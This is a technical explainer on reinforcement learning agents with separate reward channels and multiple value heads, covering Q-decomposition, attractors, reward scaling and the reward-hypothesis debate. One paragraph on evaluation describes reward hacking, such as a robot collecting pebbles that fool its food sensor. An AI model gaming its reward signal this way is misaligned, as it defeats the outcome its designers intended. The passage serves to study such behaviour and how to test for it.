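# Separate reward channels and multiple value functions in reinforcement learning agents

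## One reward number or several: the basic concepts

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical score called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward over time. The reward is usually a single number per step, even when the designer cares about several things. For example, if a robot should find food and avoid damage, the designer adds a score for each, and the robot receives only the sum.

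Other designs add the rewards later or not at all. They report food and damage on separate reward channels and learn a separate estimate of future reward for each. Some agents also learn thousands of predictions about signals that are not rewards. Researchers hope that keeping an agent's learned drives apart will make them easier for people to understand, easier to change after training, and harder to exploit. But "apart" can mean several things, and these benefits are more plausible for some meanings than for others.

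### States, policies and returns

At each time step, a small foraging robot is in some state $s$ (its position and battery level) and picks an action $a$ using a rule called its policy, $\pi$. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the robot a reward, which is +10 for food, −2 for scraped paint and −20 for falling into a ditch. The standard model of this loop, the Markov decision process, assumes that the state contains everything relevant to what comes next.

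The robot should care about later rewards as well as the next one. Its return from time $t$ is the discounted sum

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \cdots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that lie further off. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length survey of the field, gives a handy conversion: a discount of $1 - 1/T$ corresponds to a horizon of roughly $T$ steps. An agent that takes ten steps a second with $\gamma = 0.95$ therefore looks about two seconds ahead.

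The value function $V_\pi(s)$ is the return the agent can expect from state $s$ if it follows policy $\pi$. The action-value function $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the return it can expect if it first takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. Suppose the robot can reach its food by two routes, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The short route runs along the ditch. The robot reaches the edge on the first step, and the trip ends on the second, when it gets the food and a scrape. This route's value is $0.9 \times (10 - 2) = 7.2$. The detour causes no scrapes but takes six steps to reach the food, so its value is $0.9^5 \times 10 \approx 5.9$. The short route is therefore better, provided that the robot doesn't fall in. Because values depend on the policy, the same route would have a lower value for a clumsier robot.

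### Learning values from errors

The robot does not know these values at the start and has to estimate them. It could finish many trips and average the returns, but such averages are noisy and it would learn nothing until each trip ended. Temporal-difference learning updates after every step instead. The agent compares its old estimate with the reward it has just received plus its estimate for the state it has just reached:

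$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

This $\delta_t$ is the temporal-difference error, and the agent moves $V(s_t)$ by a small fraction of it. If the robot values its starting point at 5, takes one unrewarded step, and reaches a place it values at 8, the error is $0 + 7.2 - 5 = 2.2$. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate for the starting point rises to 5.22. Moving an estimate towards a target that itself contains an estimate is called bootstrapping.

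To choose actions, the agent needs $Q$ rather than $V$, and it must then decide which next action to bootstrap from. Two classic algorithms differ in this choice. Sarsa uses the action $a'$ that the agent takes in the next state $s'$, so its target is $r + \gamma Q(s', a')$. It is named after the five quantities in its update: state, action, reward, state, action. Q-learning uses the best next action whether or not the agent takes it, so its target is $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$.

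The difference matters whenever the agent sometimes takes an action other than the best one, as it must while learning. Suppose that one time in ten the robot's exploration sends it sideways off the edge. Q-learning ignores those falls when it values the short route, because the best action at the edge is still to carry on, and it settles at 7.2. This is correct for a robot that always takes the best action. Sarsa includes the falls in its average and settles at $0.9 \times (0.9 \times 8 - 0.1 \times 20) = 4.68$, which is correct for a robot that keeps exploring. The detour is still worth 5.9, because a misstep there does no harm, so the Sarsa robot takes the detour while the Q-learning robot walks along the edge and sometimes falls.

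Researchers call Sarsa on-policy, since it evaluates the behaviour that produces the data, and Q-learning off-policy. Off-policy learning is useful in practice because it can use old logs or data from a system that never learned. However, Murphy describes how value estimates can diverge when an agent combines off-policy data with bootstrapping and a function approximator such as a neural network. In the standard demonstration, a problem with seven states, every reward is zero and so the correct values are all zero, yet the learned parameters grow without bound. An agent that learns many value functions about policies it is not following takes on this risk for each one.

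Both algorithms derive their policy from the $Q$ values. An actor-critic agent stores its policy separately, as the actor, and trains it directly to make good actions more probable, while the critic estimates values. The actor learns from the advantage, $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. Subtracting the baseline $V(s)$ reduces the noise in the actor's updates. Because the actor and critic are separate, a designer can add more critics and keep a single actor.

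### Channels, heads and the rule that combines them

If a robot's food sensor and damage sensor produce separate reward signals, each signal is a reward channel. The summed reward is a weighted total of the channels, $r = w_{f}\, r^{\text{food}} + w_{d}\, r^{\text{damage}}$, usually with weights that the designer fixes in advance. Summing loses information. With both weights at 1, a step with a food reward of +10 and a damage reward of −10 has the same summed reward as a step on which nothing happened.

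An agent that keeps the channels can learn a value head for each, that is, an output of its network that estimates the future total of one channel. Every head $i$ has its own temporal-difference error:

$$\delta^i_t = r^i_{t+1} + \gamma V^i(s_{t+1}) - V^i(s_t)$$

At the edge of the ditch, the food head would assign "carry on" a value of 10 and the damage head would assign it −2, while the summed agent stores only the total, 8.

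The robot has one body, so something must still turn two numbers into one choice. This is the aggregation rule. The simplest is the weighted sum again, applied to values this time. Another rule discards every action whose predicted damage exceeds a limit and takes the most food among the rest; yet another scores each action by its worst channel. An agent can also aggregate at different points: on the rewards before any learning, on the value estimates when it picks an action, or on the advantages when it updates the actor. Aggregating the rewards first gives back the standard design. (Whether one number could express every goal a designer might have is an old dispute about what its proponents call the reward hypothesis.)

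### Predictions of things that are not rewards

Nothing in temporal-difference learning requires the signal to be a reward. Replace it with any other measured quantity and the same update learns to predict that quantity's discounted future total. The result is a general value function, or GVF. Modayil and Abbas (2023), in *Towards model-free RL algorithms that scale well with unstructured data*, define one by three ingredients, a cumulant $C$, a discount $\gamma$ and a policy $\pi$:

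$$v^{C,\gamma,\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,C_{t+1} + \gamma C_{t+2} + \gamma^2 C_{t+3} + \cdots \mid s_t = s,\ \text{actions from } \pi\,\right]$$

The cumulant is the signal whose total a general value function (GVF) predicts. It might be motor current or a light sensor reading. If it is the reward, the GVF is an ordinary value function, and if it is one reward channel, the GVF is a value head. *Discovering Object-Centric Generalized Value Functions From Pixels* (2023) calls cumulants questions and the learned functions answers.

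The discount sets the time scale, and it need not be constant. *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2017) makes it depend on the transition between two states, and gives the example of a simulated taxi that predicts whether it will hit a wall. The discount is zero on any move that leaves the taxi where it was, so the sum stops at the first collision. With a cumulant of 1 for a collision and a discount of 1 on all other moves, the prediction is the probability of a collision under the chosen policy. That policy may be hypothetical. For example, the foraging robot could learn how much damage it would suffer by driving straight ahead for the next ten seconds, even if it never intends to drive that way.

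### Four kinds of "many"

Descriptions of these systems tend to run together many rewards, many value heads, many predictions and many policies.

The term "many rewards" describes only the signals that the environment or the designer supplies, not the agent. Modayil and Abbas built a test world from several copies of a simple video game in which a paddle must catch a falling ball. Each copy produces its own reward. The agent sends one action to all the copies at once and receives the sum of their rewards, so it has many sources of reward but only one reward channel.

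Multiple value heads are part of an agent's critic. They may determine the agent's actions through an aggregation rule, or they may only be displayed for the engineer while a summed value determines the actions. The two arrangements can look the same on a dashboard, but only the first justifies describing the heads as the agent's drives.

An agent can also learn predictions without treating the predicted outcomes as goals. Modayil and Abbas's agent, for example, first learns a simple one-step prediction of its reward and identifies the inputs that carry the most weight. It uses those inputs as the cumulants of new GVFs, two for every copy of the game, and trains a small neural network to estimate each GVF. It discards these estimates but feeds the 256 internal features from each network into one final value estimate for the summed reward, which alone selects actions. Such an agent may predict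 very accurately that a ball will land in a certain place without having any goal of making it land there. The prediction affects its behaviour only so far as the features help it earn reward. Horde, an early architecture with many GVF learners, included both predictors and learners with control tasks of their own, so the number of learners does not determine whether any of them pursue goals.

The last distinction is whether the heads make predictions about one shared policy or many separate ones. A shared-policy head predicts its channel's return if the whole robot keeps acting as it does, while a separate-policy head predicts the return if its own channel had sole control. Suppose the robot at the edge of the ditch can also retreat, which ends the trip with no food and no damage. The robot's actual policy is to continue, so a shared-policy damage head predicts −2. A policy that only minimized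 damage would retreat, so a separate-policy damage head predicts 0. Running Sarsa on each channel produces shared-policy heads, because every channel bootstraps from the action the robot actually takes. Running Q-learning on each channel produces separate-policy heads when each head can choose its own best next action. An engineer who mistakes the separate-policy head's 0 for a forecast of what the robot will do will send it along the ditch expecting no damage.

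### The same question in the brain

Neuroscientists have long faced a version of this question. Bursts of activity in midbrain dopamine neurons resemble a temporal-difference error, and on the classic account, which *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2025) adopts in its model, these neurons broadcast one such signal to the circuits that act as actor and critic. If that is right, animals learn from something like a summed reward. In 2013 *Updating dopamine reward signals* still described the reward responses of dopamine neurons as largely homogeneous, with some variation for risk and salience. Later work found more variety. *Models of heterogeneous dopamine signaling in an insect learning and memory center* cites reports of mammalian subtypes that carry positive or negative signals and often project to different parts of the striatum, and *Reward Bases* offers preliminary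 evidence that some dopamine neurons track errors about one type of reward more than another. Dopamine diffuses, which should blur separate signals into one, but Wärnberg and Kumar (2023), in *Feasibility of dopamine as a vector-valued feedback signal in the basal ganglia*, found that separate signals can help even when they are mixed. In their simulation, a network had to reproduce a four-dimensional movement, and a four-part dopamine signal improved learning even when each receiving neuron got a random mixture of the parts. A uniform signal did no better than switching off learning in the striatum. The four parts were errors in dimensions of movement, not kinds of reward, so the simulation shows that the brain could deliver several signals but leaves open whether it has separate ones for hunger and pain.

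### What would count as evidence

Separate reward channels can be compared with a single summed reward on interpretability, editability and resistance to exploitation. Each comparison is fair only if both agents have the same sensors. A robot with a damage sensor will outperform one without it whether or not its rewards are separated, and this could explain many apparent successes of multi-channel agents. Extra output heads can also improve a network's internal features, as they do in Modayil and Abbas's work, but this benefit is distinct from those of keeping rewards separate.

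To be interpretable, each head must at a minimum accurately predict the reward that later arrives on its channel. Its predictions should also affect the agent's choices. For example, a change in the damage head's prediction should change the action whenever the aggregation rule implies that it will. It is stronger evidence of interpretability if people who see the separate values predict the robot's next move, or find its faults, more often than people who see only the total. People saying that they like the display is much weaker evidence.

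Editability can be tested more directly, by changing the weights and observing what the robot does. At the start of the short route, the robot's food head reads 9 and its damage head reads −1.8. Doubling the weight on damage lowers the route's score from 7.2 to 5.4, below the detour's 5.9, so the robot switches to the detour without further training. The summed agent stores only the total, 7.2, so it has no separate damage estimate to reweight. However, the separate heads still describe the old policy after the edit. If the weight on damage is instead multiplied by six, carrying on from the edge becomes worse than retreating, but the heads at the start still predict the damage to a robot that carries on. A good test would therefore compare the edited agent's behaviour at a range of weights with that of an agent retrained from scratch for each one, and would check that nothing else had changed.

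Resistance to exploitation concerns reward hacking, in which an agent raises the measured reward while lowering the outcome its designer wanted. If pebbles trigger the food sensor, the robot may learn to collect pebbles. Separate channels might help, because a surplus on one channel cannot make up for breaking a limit on another, or because an engineer might notice the food reward rising while the battery runs down. They might just as easily do nothing, because the food channel is as wrong on its own as it was in the sum, and each added channel gives the agent another sensor to fool. Testing this requires a measure of the intended outcome that the agent never trains on, such as the actual amount of food in the store, and agents trained long and hard enough to discover exploits like collecting pebbles.

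## Theory: when separate value heads add up to the same agent

Suppose an engineer replaces a robot's single value estimate with one value head for each reward channel, and the robot picks the action with the highest weighted total. Whether its behavior changes depends mostly on which policy the heads make predictions about. Heads that all predict returns under the same shared policy add up exactly to the old estimate. If each head instead predicts returns under the policy that is best for its own channel, the total is too high wherever those policies conflict, and the robot may end up doing nothing.

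### Why shared-policy heads add up

Let the summed reward be $r = \sum_i w_i r^i$, and fix one policy $\pi$ and one discount $\gamma$. Then

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k \sum_i w_i\, r^i_{t+k+1} \,\Big|\, s_t = s\Big] = \sum_i w_i\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k r^i_{t+k+1} \,\Big|\, s_t = s\Big] = \sum_i w_i V^i_\pi(s)$$

The proof only reorders two sums and uses the fact that the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. It holds even if the channels are correlated, for example because the foraging robot tends to find food and scrape its paint on the same trips. The same argument works for $Q$ values if we hold the first action fixed.

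Because the identity holds for every policy, ranking policies by their total across the heads gives the same order as ranking them by the value of the summed reward. Splitting the critic therefore gives the agent no new goals and doesn't change how it trades off its existing ones. The proof relies on a weighted sum, and the identity doesn't hold for, say, a rule that scores each action by its worst channel.

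It also relies on a common discount. An engineer might want a short horizon for food and a long one for battery charge, and the robot can still add the two heads together. But the total is then no longer the value of one summed reward with one discount, and the robot's preferences can reverse as time passes. Suppose a fork in the path leads to food worth 10 on one side and a charger worth 8 on the other, and the food head has a discount of 0.5 and the charging head 0.9. Three steps before the fork, the food is worth $10 \times 0.5^3 = 1.25$ and the charger $8 \times 0.9^3 \approx 5.8$, so a robot that had to commit there would choose the charger. At the fork, the values are 10 and 8, so the robot takes the food.

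With a common discount, the temporal-difference errors also add up. If $V = \sum_i w_i V^i$, substituting into the definition of the error gives $\delta_t = \sum_i w_i \delta^i_t$. Suppose one robot keeps its $Q$ values in a lookup table and runs Sarsa on each channel, while a second does the same with the summed reward. If the first robot's heads start at values that add up to the second robot's, and all of them use the same learning rate, they will still add up after every update. Given the same random exploration, the two robots will always take the same actions. The only difference is that an engineer can see each channel's values in the first robot.

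When the heads are outputs of a neural network, separating them can change how the network learns, though not the correct values. Such a network usually learns by reducing a squared error. Suppose the food head is 3 too high and the damage head is 3 too low. The mistakes cancel in a summed critic, so it has zero error and learns nothing from this step. The separate heads have a combined squared error of $9 + 9 = 18$, and training corrects both. These extra corrections might help the network find useful features sooner, or they might use up capacity on details that never affect a choice.

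One model of dopamine uses the same algebra to split the prediction error among neurons. The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine’s link to reward* describes recordings by Ben Engelhard, Ilana Witten and colleagues from mice navigating a virtual maze, in which some dopamine neurons responded to visual cues and others to movement. In the feature-specific model that Witten, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues published in 2024, each neuron receives only some of the features from which the brain predicts reward. If value is a weighted sum of $N$ features, $V = \sum_i \theta_i \phi_i$, then neuron $i$ can compute $\delta^i_t = r_{t+1}/N + \gamma\theta_i\phi_i(s_{t+1}) - \theta_i\phi_i(s_t)$, and the $N$ errors add up to the ordinary prediction error. Unlike *Reward Bases*, this model has a single reward, so variety among dopamine neurons is not in itself evidence that the brain has separate reward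 channels for hunger and pain. *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* later described a visual signal that fits the model, although the signal might come from the superior colliculus, a visual area of the midbrain, rather than from the circuit in the model. Joshua Dudman, a neuroscientist who favours another theory, told The Transmitter that the model matches the data only qualitatively.

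### Separate-policy heads overrate waiting

The identity fails for separate-policy heads, because each one bootstraps from its own best next action. For any action $a$, a head's value $Q^i(s,a)$ is at most $\max_{a'} Q^i(s,a')$. Multiplying by non-negative weights, adding over the heads and then choosing the best $a$ gives

$$\max_a \sum_i w_i Q^i(s,a) \;\le\; \sum_i w_i \max_a Q^i(s,a)$$

The left side evaluates all channels at the single action the agent takes, while the right side evaluates each channel at its own best action. The two sides are equal only if one action is best for every channel with a positive weight. Separate-policy heads bootstrap from the right side, so their sum overestimates the value of any state where the channels have different best actions.

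A small example shows how damaging this can be. An agent can go left for a reward of 1 on channel A, or right for a reward of 1 on channel B, and either move ends the episode. It can also wait, which gives no reward and leaves it where it is. The discount factor is 0.9. The table gives the value of each action, assuming the shared-policy agent's policy is to go left.

| | Left | Right | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
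| Separate-policy head A | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Separate-policy head B | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| **Total** | 1 | 1 | **1.8** |
| Shared-policy head A | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Shared-policy head B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | 1 | 1 | **0.9** |

Each separate-policy head gives the correct value for an agent that cares only about that head's channel. Such an agent could wait one step and then go left for channel A, or right for channel B, which is worth 0.9 in either case. But the actual agent can't do both. It scores waiting at 1.8 and acting at 1, so it waits, returns to the same state, and keeps waiting forever. Anyone who explained its behaviour from these heads would report that it expects 0.9 on each channel, but it never receives any reward on either.

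With shared-policy heads, only the channel that the agent will serve contributes to the value of waiting. The total is 0.9, and the agent acts. (If it chose between left and right by tossing a coin, each head's value for waiting would be 0.45, with the same total.) An agent that started out always waiting would not get stuck either, because both heads' values for waiting would be 0 under that policy, so acting would have the higher value from the start.

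Penalizing the agent for waiting makes it move only if the penalty exceeds 0.8 per step. Suppose a penalty of 0.5 per wait is put on another channel, with its own separate-policy head. A policy that only minimized the penalty would end the episode on the very next step, so this head values waiting at −0.5, as though the penalty would apply just once. Waiting still scores $1.8 - 0.5 = 1.3$, while taking either prize scores 1, so the agent goes on waiting and its discounted penalty comes to $0.5 / (1 - 0.9) = 5$.

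### Q-decomposition and GM-Sarsa

Two papers from 2003 concluded that, in practice, the heads should learn about the policy the agent actually follows. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, build an agent out of subagents, each with its own reward function and learning process. Every subagent sends a central arbitrator its $Q$ value for each possible action, and the arbitrator takes the action with the highest sum. They prefer this to designs in which subagents only recommend actions. One reason is that if one subagent recommends left and another recommends right, the arbitrator receives no information about a middle path worth 0.8 to each of them, although its total of 1.6 would be higher than the total for either recommendation.

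Their main result is that the whole agent reaches a globally optimal policy if every subagent runs Sarsa, whereas local Q-learning leads to suboptimal behaviour. The Sarsa result holds because the subagents' errors add up, so together they are in effect one Sarsa learner trained on the summed reward, with the same guarantees. One of the standard conditions for those guarantees is that exploration falls to zero over time. A robot that keeps taking exploratory actions one time in ten will still learn to take the detour round the ditch, with or without separate heads.

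Sprague and Ballard (2003), in *Multiple-Goal Reinforcement Learning with Modular Sarsa(0)*, arrived at the same design from the problem of pursuing several goals at once. They model each sub-goal as its own Markov decision process, with all the processes sharing the same action. Earlier methods found the best policy for each process separately and then merged the results. Sprague and Ballard object that such policies may not perform well once merged, so their algorithm, GM-Sarsa(0), learns in the context of the combined task. "GM" stands for "greatest mass", which means choosing the action with the largest summed value. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, describe the two methods as equivalent.

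Such modules are appealing largely because each one can ignore most of the world. In Simpkins and Isbell's example, a rabbit on a 5 × 5 grid looks for food while avoiding a wolf. The rabbit, the food and the wolf can each be in 25 places, so a single learner has 15,625 states. A food module that ignores the wolf has only 625, as does a wolf module that ignores the food.

This saving undermines the proof. Whether the rabbit heads for its food on the next step depends on where the wolf is, so the food channel's value under the rabbit's actual policy does too. If the food module's state leaves out the wolf, the module can only learn an average over the wolf's possible positions, and the sum of such averages is no longer exactly the value of the summed reward. Russell and Zimdars say that local $Q$ functions sometimes need much smaller state and action spaces. However, Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues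 (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, point out that Russell and Zimdars's analysis does not let subagents train on a local state space. They also criticize Sprague and Ballard for not addressing the problem that a module with a partial view can't estimate the agent's policy accurately, which puts convergence at risk.

### Attractors

Laroche and colleagues call the subagents "advisors" and classify them by the policy they evaluate. Their "egocentric" advisors are separate-policy heads, while their "empathic" advisors are shared-policy heads, which bootstrap from the action the aggregation rule would choose. If every advisor sees the full state, the empathic design converges to the globally optimal policy, by much the same argument as for Sarsa subagents.

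"Agnostic" advisors predict the return if all later actions are random. Their predictions add up correctly because they all evaluate the same policy, but the agent won't act randomly. An agent that relies on them will avoid crossing a narrow bridge, for example, because a random walker would probably fall off. The Hybrid Reward Architecture, which split the reward in the game Ms. Pac-Man into many channels, used heads of this kind with some success. In general, though, additivity is only useful if the shared policy is close to the one the agent will follow.

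The waiting example is a case of what Laroche and colleagues call an attractor. This is a state $x$ in which

$$\max_a \sum_j w_j Q^j(x,a) \;<\; \gamma \sum_j w_j \max_a Q^j(x,a)$$

where the left side covers the actions that lead somewhere and the right side is the score that staying put would have. They prove that an egocentric agent in such a state will stay there if it can. They compare it to Buridan's ass, the hungry and thirsty donkey that dies because it can't decide between eating and drinking. But the donkey's options are equally good, and a random choice would save it. In an attractor the agent strictly prefers to wait, so breaking ties at random doesn't help. If the two prizes are $r_1$ and $r_2$, the agent waits whenever $\gamma$ exceeds both $r_1/(r_1+r_2)$ and $r_2/(r_1+r_2)$. With a discount of 0.9, it will wait unless one prize is at least nine times the other.

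The goals don't have to be incompatible. Laroche and colleagues give the example of an agent with a wall to its south, a piece of fruit two moves away in each of the other three directions, and enough time to collect all three. Moving towards one fruit takes the agent further from the other two, so the move scores $\gamma + 2\gamma^3$. Bumping into the wall scores $3\gamma^2$, which is higher for any discount between 0.5 and 1, though only slightly at 0.9 (2.43 against 2.36). The agent therefore walks into the wall indefinitely. An attractor can also occur without an action that leaves the agent in place, because the agent can wander around a group of similar states without ever completing a goal.

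A task has no attractors if no action is ever worse for any advisor than losing a turn. This may be true in a scheduling problem where each advisor is responsible for one job, but it is not true of navigation, where a step towards one place is often a step away from another. For deterministic tasks with no negative rewards, in which the agent can undo any move, Laroche and colleagues prove that a discount of at most $1/(|A|-1)$ rules out attractors, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. With four directions of movement, this bound is one third, which gives a horizon of about a step and a half. An agent without attractors keeps making progress on some goal, but it is not necessarily optimal.

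They tested the advisors in Pac-Boy, a maze game with up to 75 pieces of fruit worth +1 each and two randomly moving ghosts that subtract 10 points when they touch the player. Each fruit location had its own advisor, whose only input was the player's position and whether that fruit was still there. With a discount of 0.9, egocentric advisors sent the player to the middle of the maze, where it stood still until a ghost came close. It dodged the ghosts perfectly but barely outscored a simple linear Q-learner. With a discount of 0.4, the same design was nearly optimal. Empathic advisors were nearly optimal at a discount of 0.9, even though their partial view of the state meant they weren't guaranteed to converge.

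A low discount factor therefore avoids attractors, but it also makes distant rewards very small. At 0.4, a fruit reached on the sixth move is worth only about 0.01. When Laroche and colleagues added random noise to the rewards, the egocentric agent could no longer detect distant fruit. The empathic agent outperformed it even when the noise in the empathic agent's rewards had 100 times the variance.

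One reason to use separate-policy heads despite these problems is that their targets are much simpler. How much a fruit is worth to an agent that pursues nothing else depends only on the distance, whereas its value under the shared policy depends on the order in which the agent will visit all the others. The target also doesn't change while the other heads are learning. Laroche and colleagues tested the effect of this simplicity on a 5 × 5 grid with five pieces of fruit. They calculated the correct values exactly and trained the same small network on 1,000 examples of each kind. An agent with perfect optimal values would have done much better than one with perfect egocentric values. But the egocentric values were easier for the network to learn, so the agent using the learned egocentric values did better until the discount came close to 1 and attractors appeared. Training was faster still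 when the network predicted a separate value for each fruit rather than their sum. This comparison is the most relevant to the case for separate heads, because both versions had the same information and the same target total. However, the experiment was small and supervised, and the network never had to find a policy.

### When a point means different things on different channels

So far, one point on channel A has been worth the same as one point on channel B. That is easy to arrange when one person writes all the rewards. But if an engineer takes a food module from one project and a damage module from another, there is no reason to expect their points to match. Multiplying all of a module's rewards by 10 leaves its own best policy unchanged, because every option's value is multiplied by 10 and their ranking stays the same. But it gives the module ten times the influence when its values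 are added to those of other modules. The engineer therefore can't tell whether a module's scale is right by inspecting that module alone.

It would be convenient to have an aggregation rule that ignored scale. Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, proved that any such rule must have some other defect. As Simpkins and Isbell set out the result, an ideal rule would have five properties:

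- It works for any set of modules.
- It selects an action that every module prefers.
- Its choice between two actions doesn't depend on whether some other action is available.
- Its choice doesn't change if the $Q$ values of one module are rescaled.
- No single module always gets its way.

With three or more actions, no rule has all five. The result rests on Arrow's theorem about voting. Roughly, if a module's scale carries no information, then preferring left to right "by 2 points" means nothing without a third action to compare the gap against. But the choice between left and right is not allowed to depend on a third action. The rule can therefore use only each module's ranking of the actions, and majority preferences based on rankings can form a cycle. Suppose one module ranks the actions left, right, wait; another ranks them right, wait, left; and a third ranks them wait, left, right.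 Two out of three then prefer left to right, two prefer right to wait, and two prefer wait to left.

Adding $Q$ values avoids the circle by letting each channel's scale affect the choice. Engineers often try to fix the scales by normalizing, and the effect depends on what they divide by. If they divide each channel's reward by a constant, they have chosen new weights. The heads still add up, but the agent optimizes a different sum. If they divide by a running measure of how much the channel varies, the weights change during training without anyone choosing the new ones. For instance, as the robot learns to avoid the ditch, the typical variation in its damage reward might fall from 5 to 0.5, and each scrape would then count ten times as much against food as it did before.

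Normalising the $Q$ values separately in each state causes a different problem, because an option that the robot would never take can change its choice between two others. Say the food head gives the short route 10 and the detour 6, while the damage head gives them −2 and 0. The raw totals are 8 and 6, which favour the short route. If the robot first divides each head's values by their largest absolute value, the totals become $1 - 1 = 0$ and $0.6 + 0 = 0.6$, which favour the detour. Now add the option of driving into the ditch, with no food and a damage value of −20. The short route's damage value shrinks to −0.1 and its total rises to 0.9, so the robot goes back to the short route. Normalising this way also weights the heads differently from state to state, so in general the totals are not the values of any fixed summed reward.

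Simpkins and Isbell tested the effect of reward scale in their rabbit world. The food module received 1 for a meal and −0.1 on every other step, and the wolf module received −1 for being caught and 0.1 on every other step. They scored each agent independently of these rewards, giving 1 for each step with a meal, 0 for meeting the wolf, and 0.5 for any other step. When they multiplied the wolf module's rewards by 10, GM-Sarsa settled at a lower score. The new sum gives the wolf ten times as much weight as before, so an agent that maximizes it will miss meals. The lower score therefore isn't evidence that GM-Sarsa failed to maximize the sum it was given.

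Their alternative, Arbi-Q, trains an arbitrator to choose which module controls the rabbit in each state, instead of adding up the modules' values. The chosen module then picks its highest-valued action. Arbi-Q scored about as well as GM-Sarsa with matched scales, and its score did not drop when the wolf module's rewards grew tenfold. Whether the modules ran Sarsa or Q-learning also made no difference, because the arbitrator never uses the size of their values. *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Gupta, Anand and colleagues, addresses the same problem of mismatched scales for modules that use deep learning.

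The comparison favours Arbi-Q in one respect, because its arbitrator trained on the same score that Simpkins and Isbell used to judge the agents, while GM-Sarsa had only the modules' own rewards. Giving control to one module at a time also rules out compromises like the middle path worth 0.8 to each side. If the arbitrator has to see the full state, much of the saving from small modules disappears, because its table for the rabbit world would have 31,250 entries, against 62,500 for a single learner. Arbi-Q lets engineers reuse modules without adjusting their rewards, but someone still has to write a reward for the arbitrator that puts meals and wolves on a common scale.

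## Theory: what a reward vector can express that a weighted sum cannot

If an agent adds its reward channels using fixed weights and a common discount, a single reward could give it the same goals. Other rules for combining the channels can rank outcomes in ways that no weighted sum can. Researchers disagree about whether agents need such rules, which make learning harder.

### Is one number enough?

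Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that we can think of every goal as maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues, including Sutton, went further and proposed that maximising one number in a rich enough environment would produce perception, language, social skill and the rest of intelligence. Their best example is AlphaZero, a program that received +1 for winning a game of Go, −1 for losing and nothing in between. It still learned new openings and safe play when ahead, which earlier researchers had tried to specify separately. They discuss conflicting objectives only briefly, writing that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time and different attitudes to risk, and that a solution to the general problem will also solve the special cases.

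Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that a single reward is just a vector with one component, so methods for vectors also work on single rewards, but the reverse isn't true. They also note that animals have separate drives for hunger, thirst and avoiding pain. A defender of the single reward can answer that evolution selected for reproduction alone and produced those drives as a means to it, so an artificial agent might develop its own internal rewards in the same way. Vamplew and colleagues accept that this is conceivable but think it more practical to design the separate rewards directly. Their stronger argument, which doesn't depend on convenience, is that a weighted sum cannot produce some trade-offs, whatever the weights.

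### Three outcomes

Suppose the foraging robot has three plans for the day, each scored by the food it brings home and the charge left in its battery. Foraging all day gives (9,1), staying near the charger gives (1,9), and dividing the day gives (4,4). With positive weights $w_f$ and $w_c$, the first two plans have an average score of $5(w_f + w_c)$, so at least one of them scores higher than the divided day, which gets $4(w_f + w_c)$. No choice of positive weights therefore selects (4,4), even though neither of the other plans is better on both channels. The maximin rule, which ranks plans by their lower channel score, gives the three plans 1, 1 and 4, so it selects the divided day.

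The same gap appears in a small benchmark where a submarine trades off treasure against time. Ten of its policies are undominated, meaning that no other policy is at least as good on both channels and better on one. *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues, 2024) reports that only four of them can be optimal under a weighted sum.

Now suppose the robot tosses a coin to choose between foraging all day and staying near the charger. Each trip still ends at (9,1) or (1,9), so its smaller channel is always 1, and a robot that applies maximin to each trip prefers (4,4). But the coin toss averages (5,5), so a robot that applies maximin to the averages prefers the coin. An instruction to maximise the smaller channel must therefore specify whether it applies to each trip or to the average over trips. Vamplew and colleagues give an example of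 each. A patient weighing a treatment against its side effects cares about their own outcome, not the average over all patients, while a delivery company can reasonably care about its average time and fuel use over many trips.

### The scalar reply and the need for memory

The example shows a limit of weighted sums but not yet a limit of single rewards, because a designer could give the robot one reward at the end of each trip, equal to the smaller of the two channels. The plans then score 1, 1 and 4, the coin toss scores 1 on average, and an ordinary learner will choose the divided day.

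The reply fails when the rule applies to averages. Whatever numbers we assign to the outcomes, the expected score of a coin toss lies between the scores of its two results, yet maximin on averages gives the toss 5 and each result 1. One could object that this preference is unstable, because if the coin lands on foraging and the robot can still change plans, it will prefer to switch to the divided day. One could also treat a thousand trips as one long trip and reward the robot for the smaller of the grand totals. This turns the average back into an outcome, but the robot must then track its totals across all thousand trips.

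Even within one trip, rewards usually arrive step by step, and applying the rule at each step gives the wrong answer. If the first step yields (4,0) and the second (0,4), the smaller channel is 0 both times, but the smaller total is 4. A designer can fix this by paying the change in the score. If $u$ is the rule and $R_t$ the vector of totals so far, the reward is

$$r_{t+1} = u(R_{t+1}) - u(R_t)$$

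Without discounting, these rewards, here 0 and then 4, add up to the final score. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give the same construction for any numerical score on histories. They point out that the reward then depends in general on the whole history, which an agent with limited memory may be unable to store.

The agent needs this memory to act well, whoever computes the reward. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) describes a task in which the first step yields (4,0) or (0,4) at random and leads to the same state either way. The agent then chooses between the same two rewards. If it remembers what it received, it can choose the other one and score 4 every time under maximin. If it doesn't, it gets (8,0) or (0,8) half the time and averages 2.

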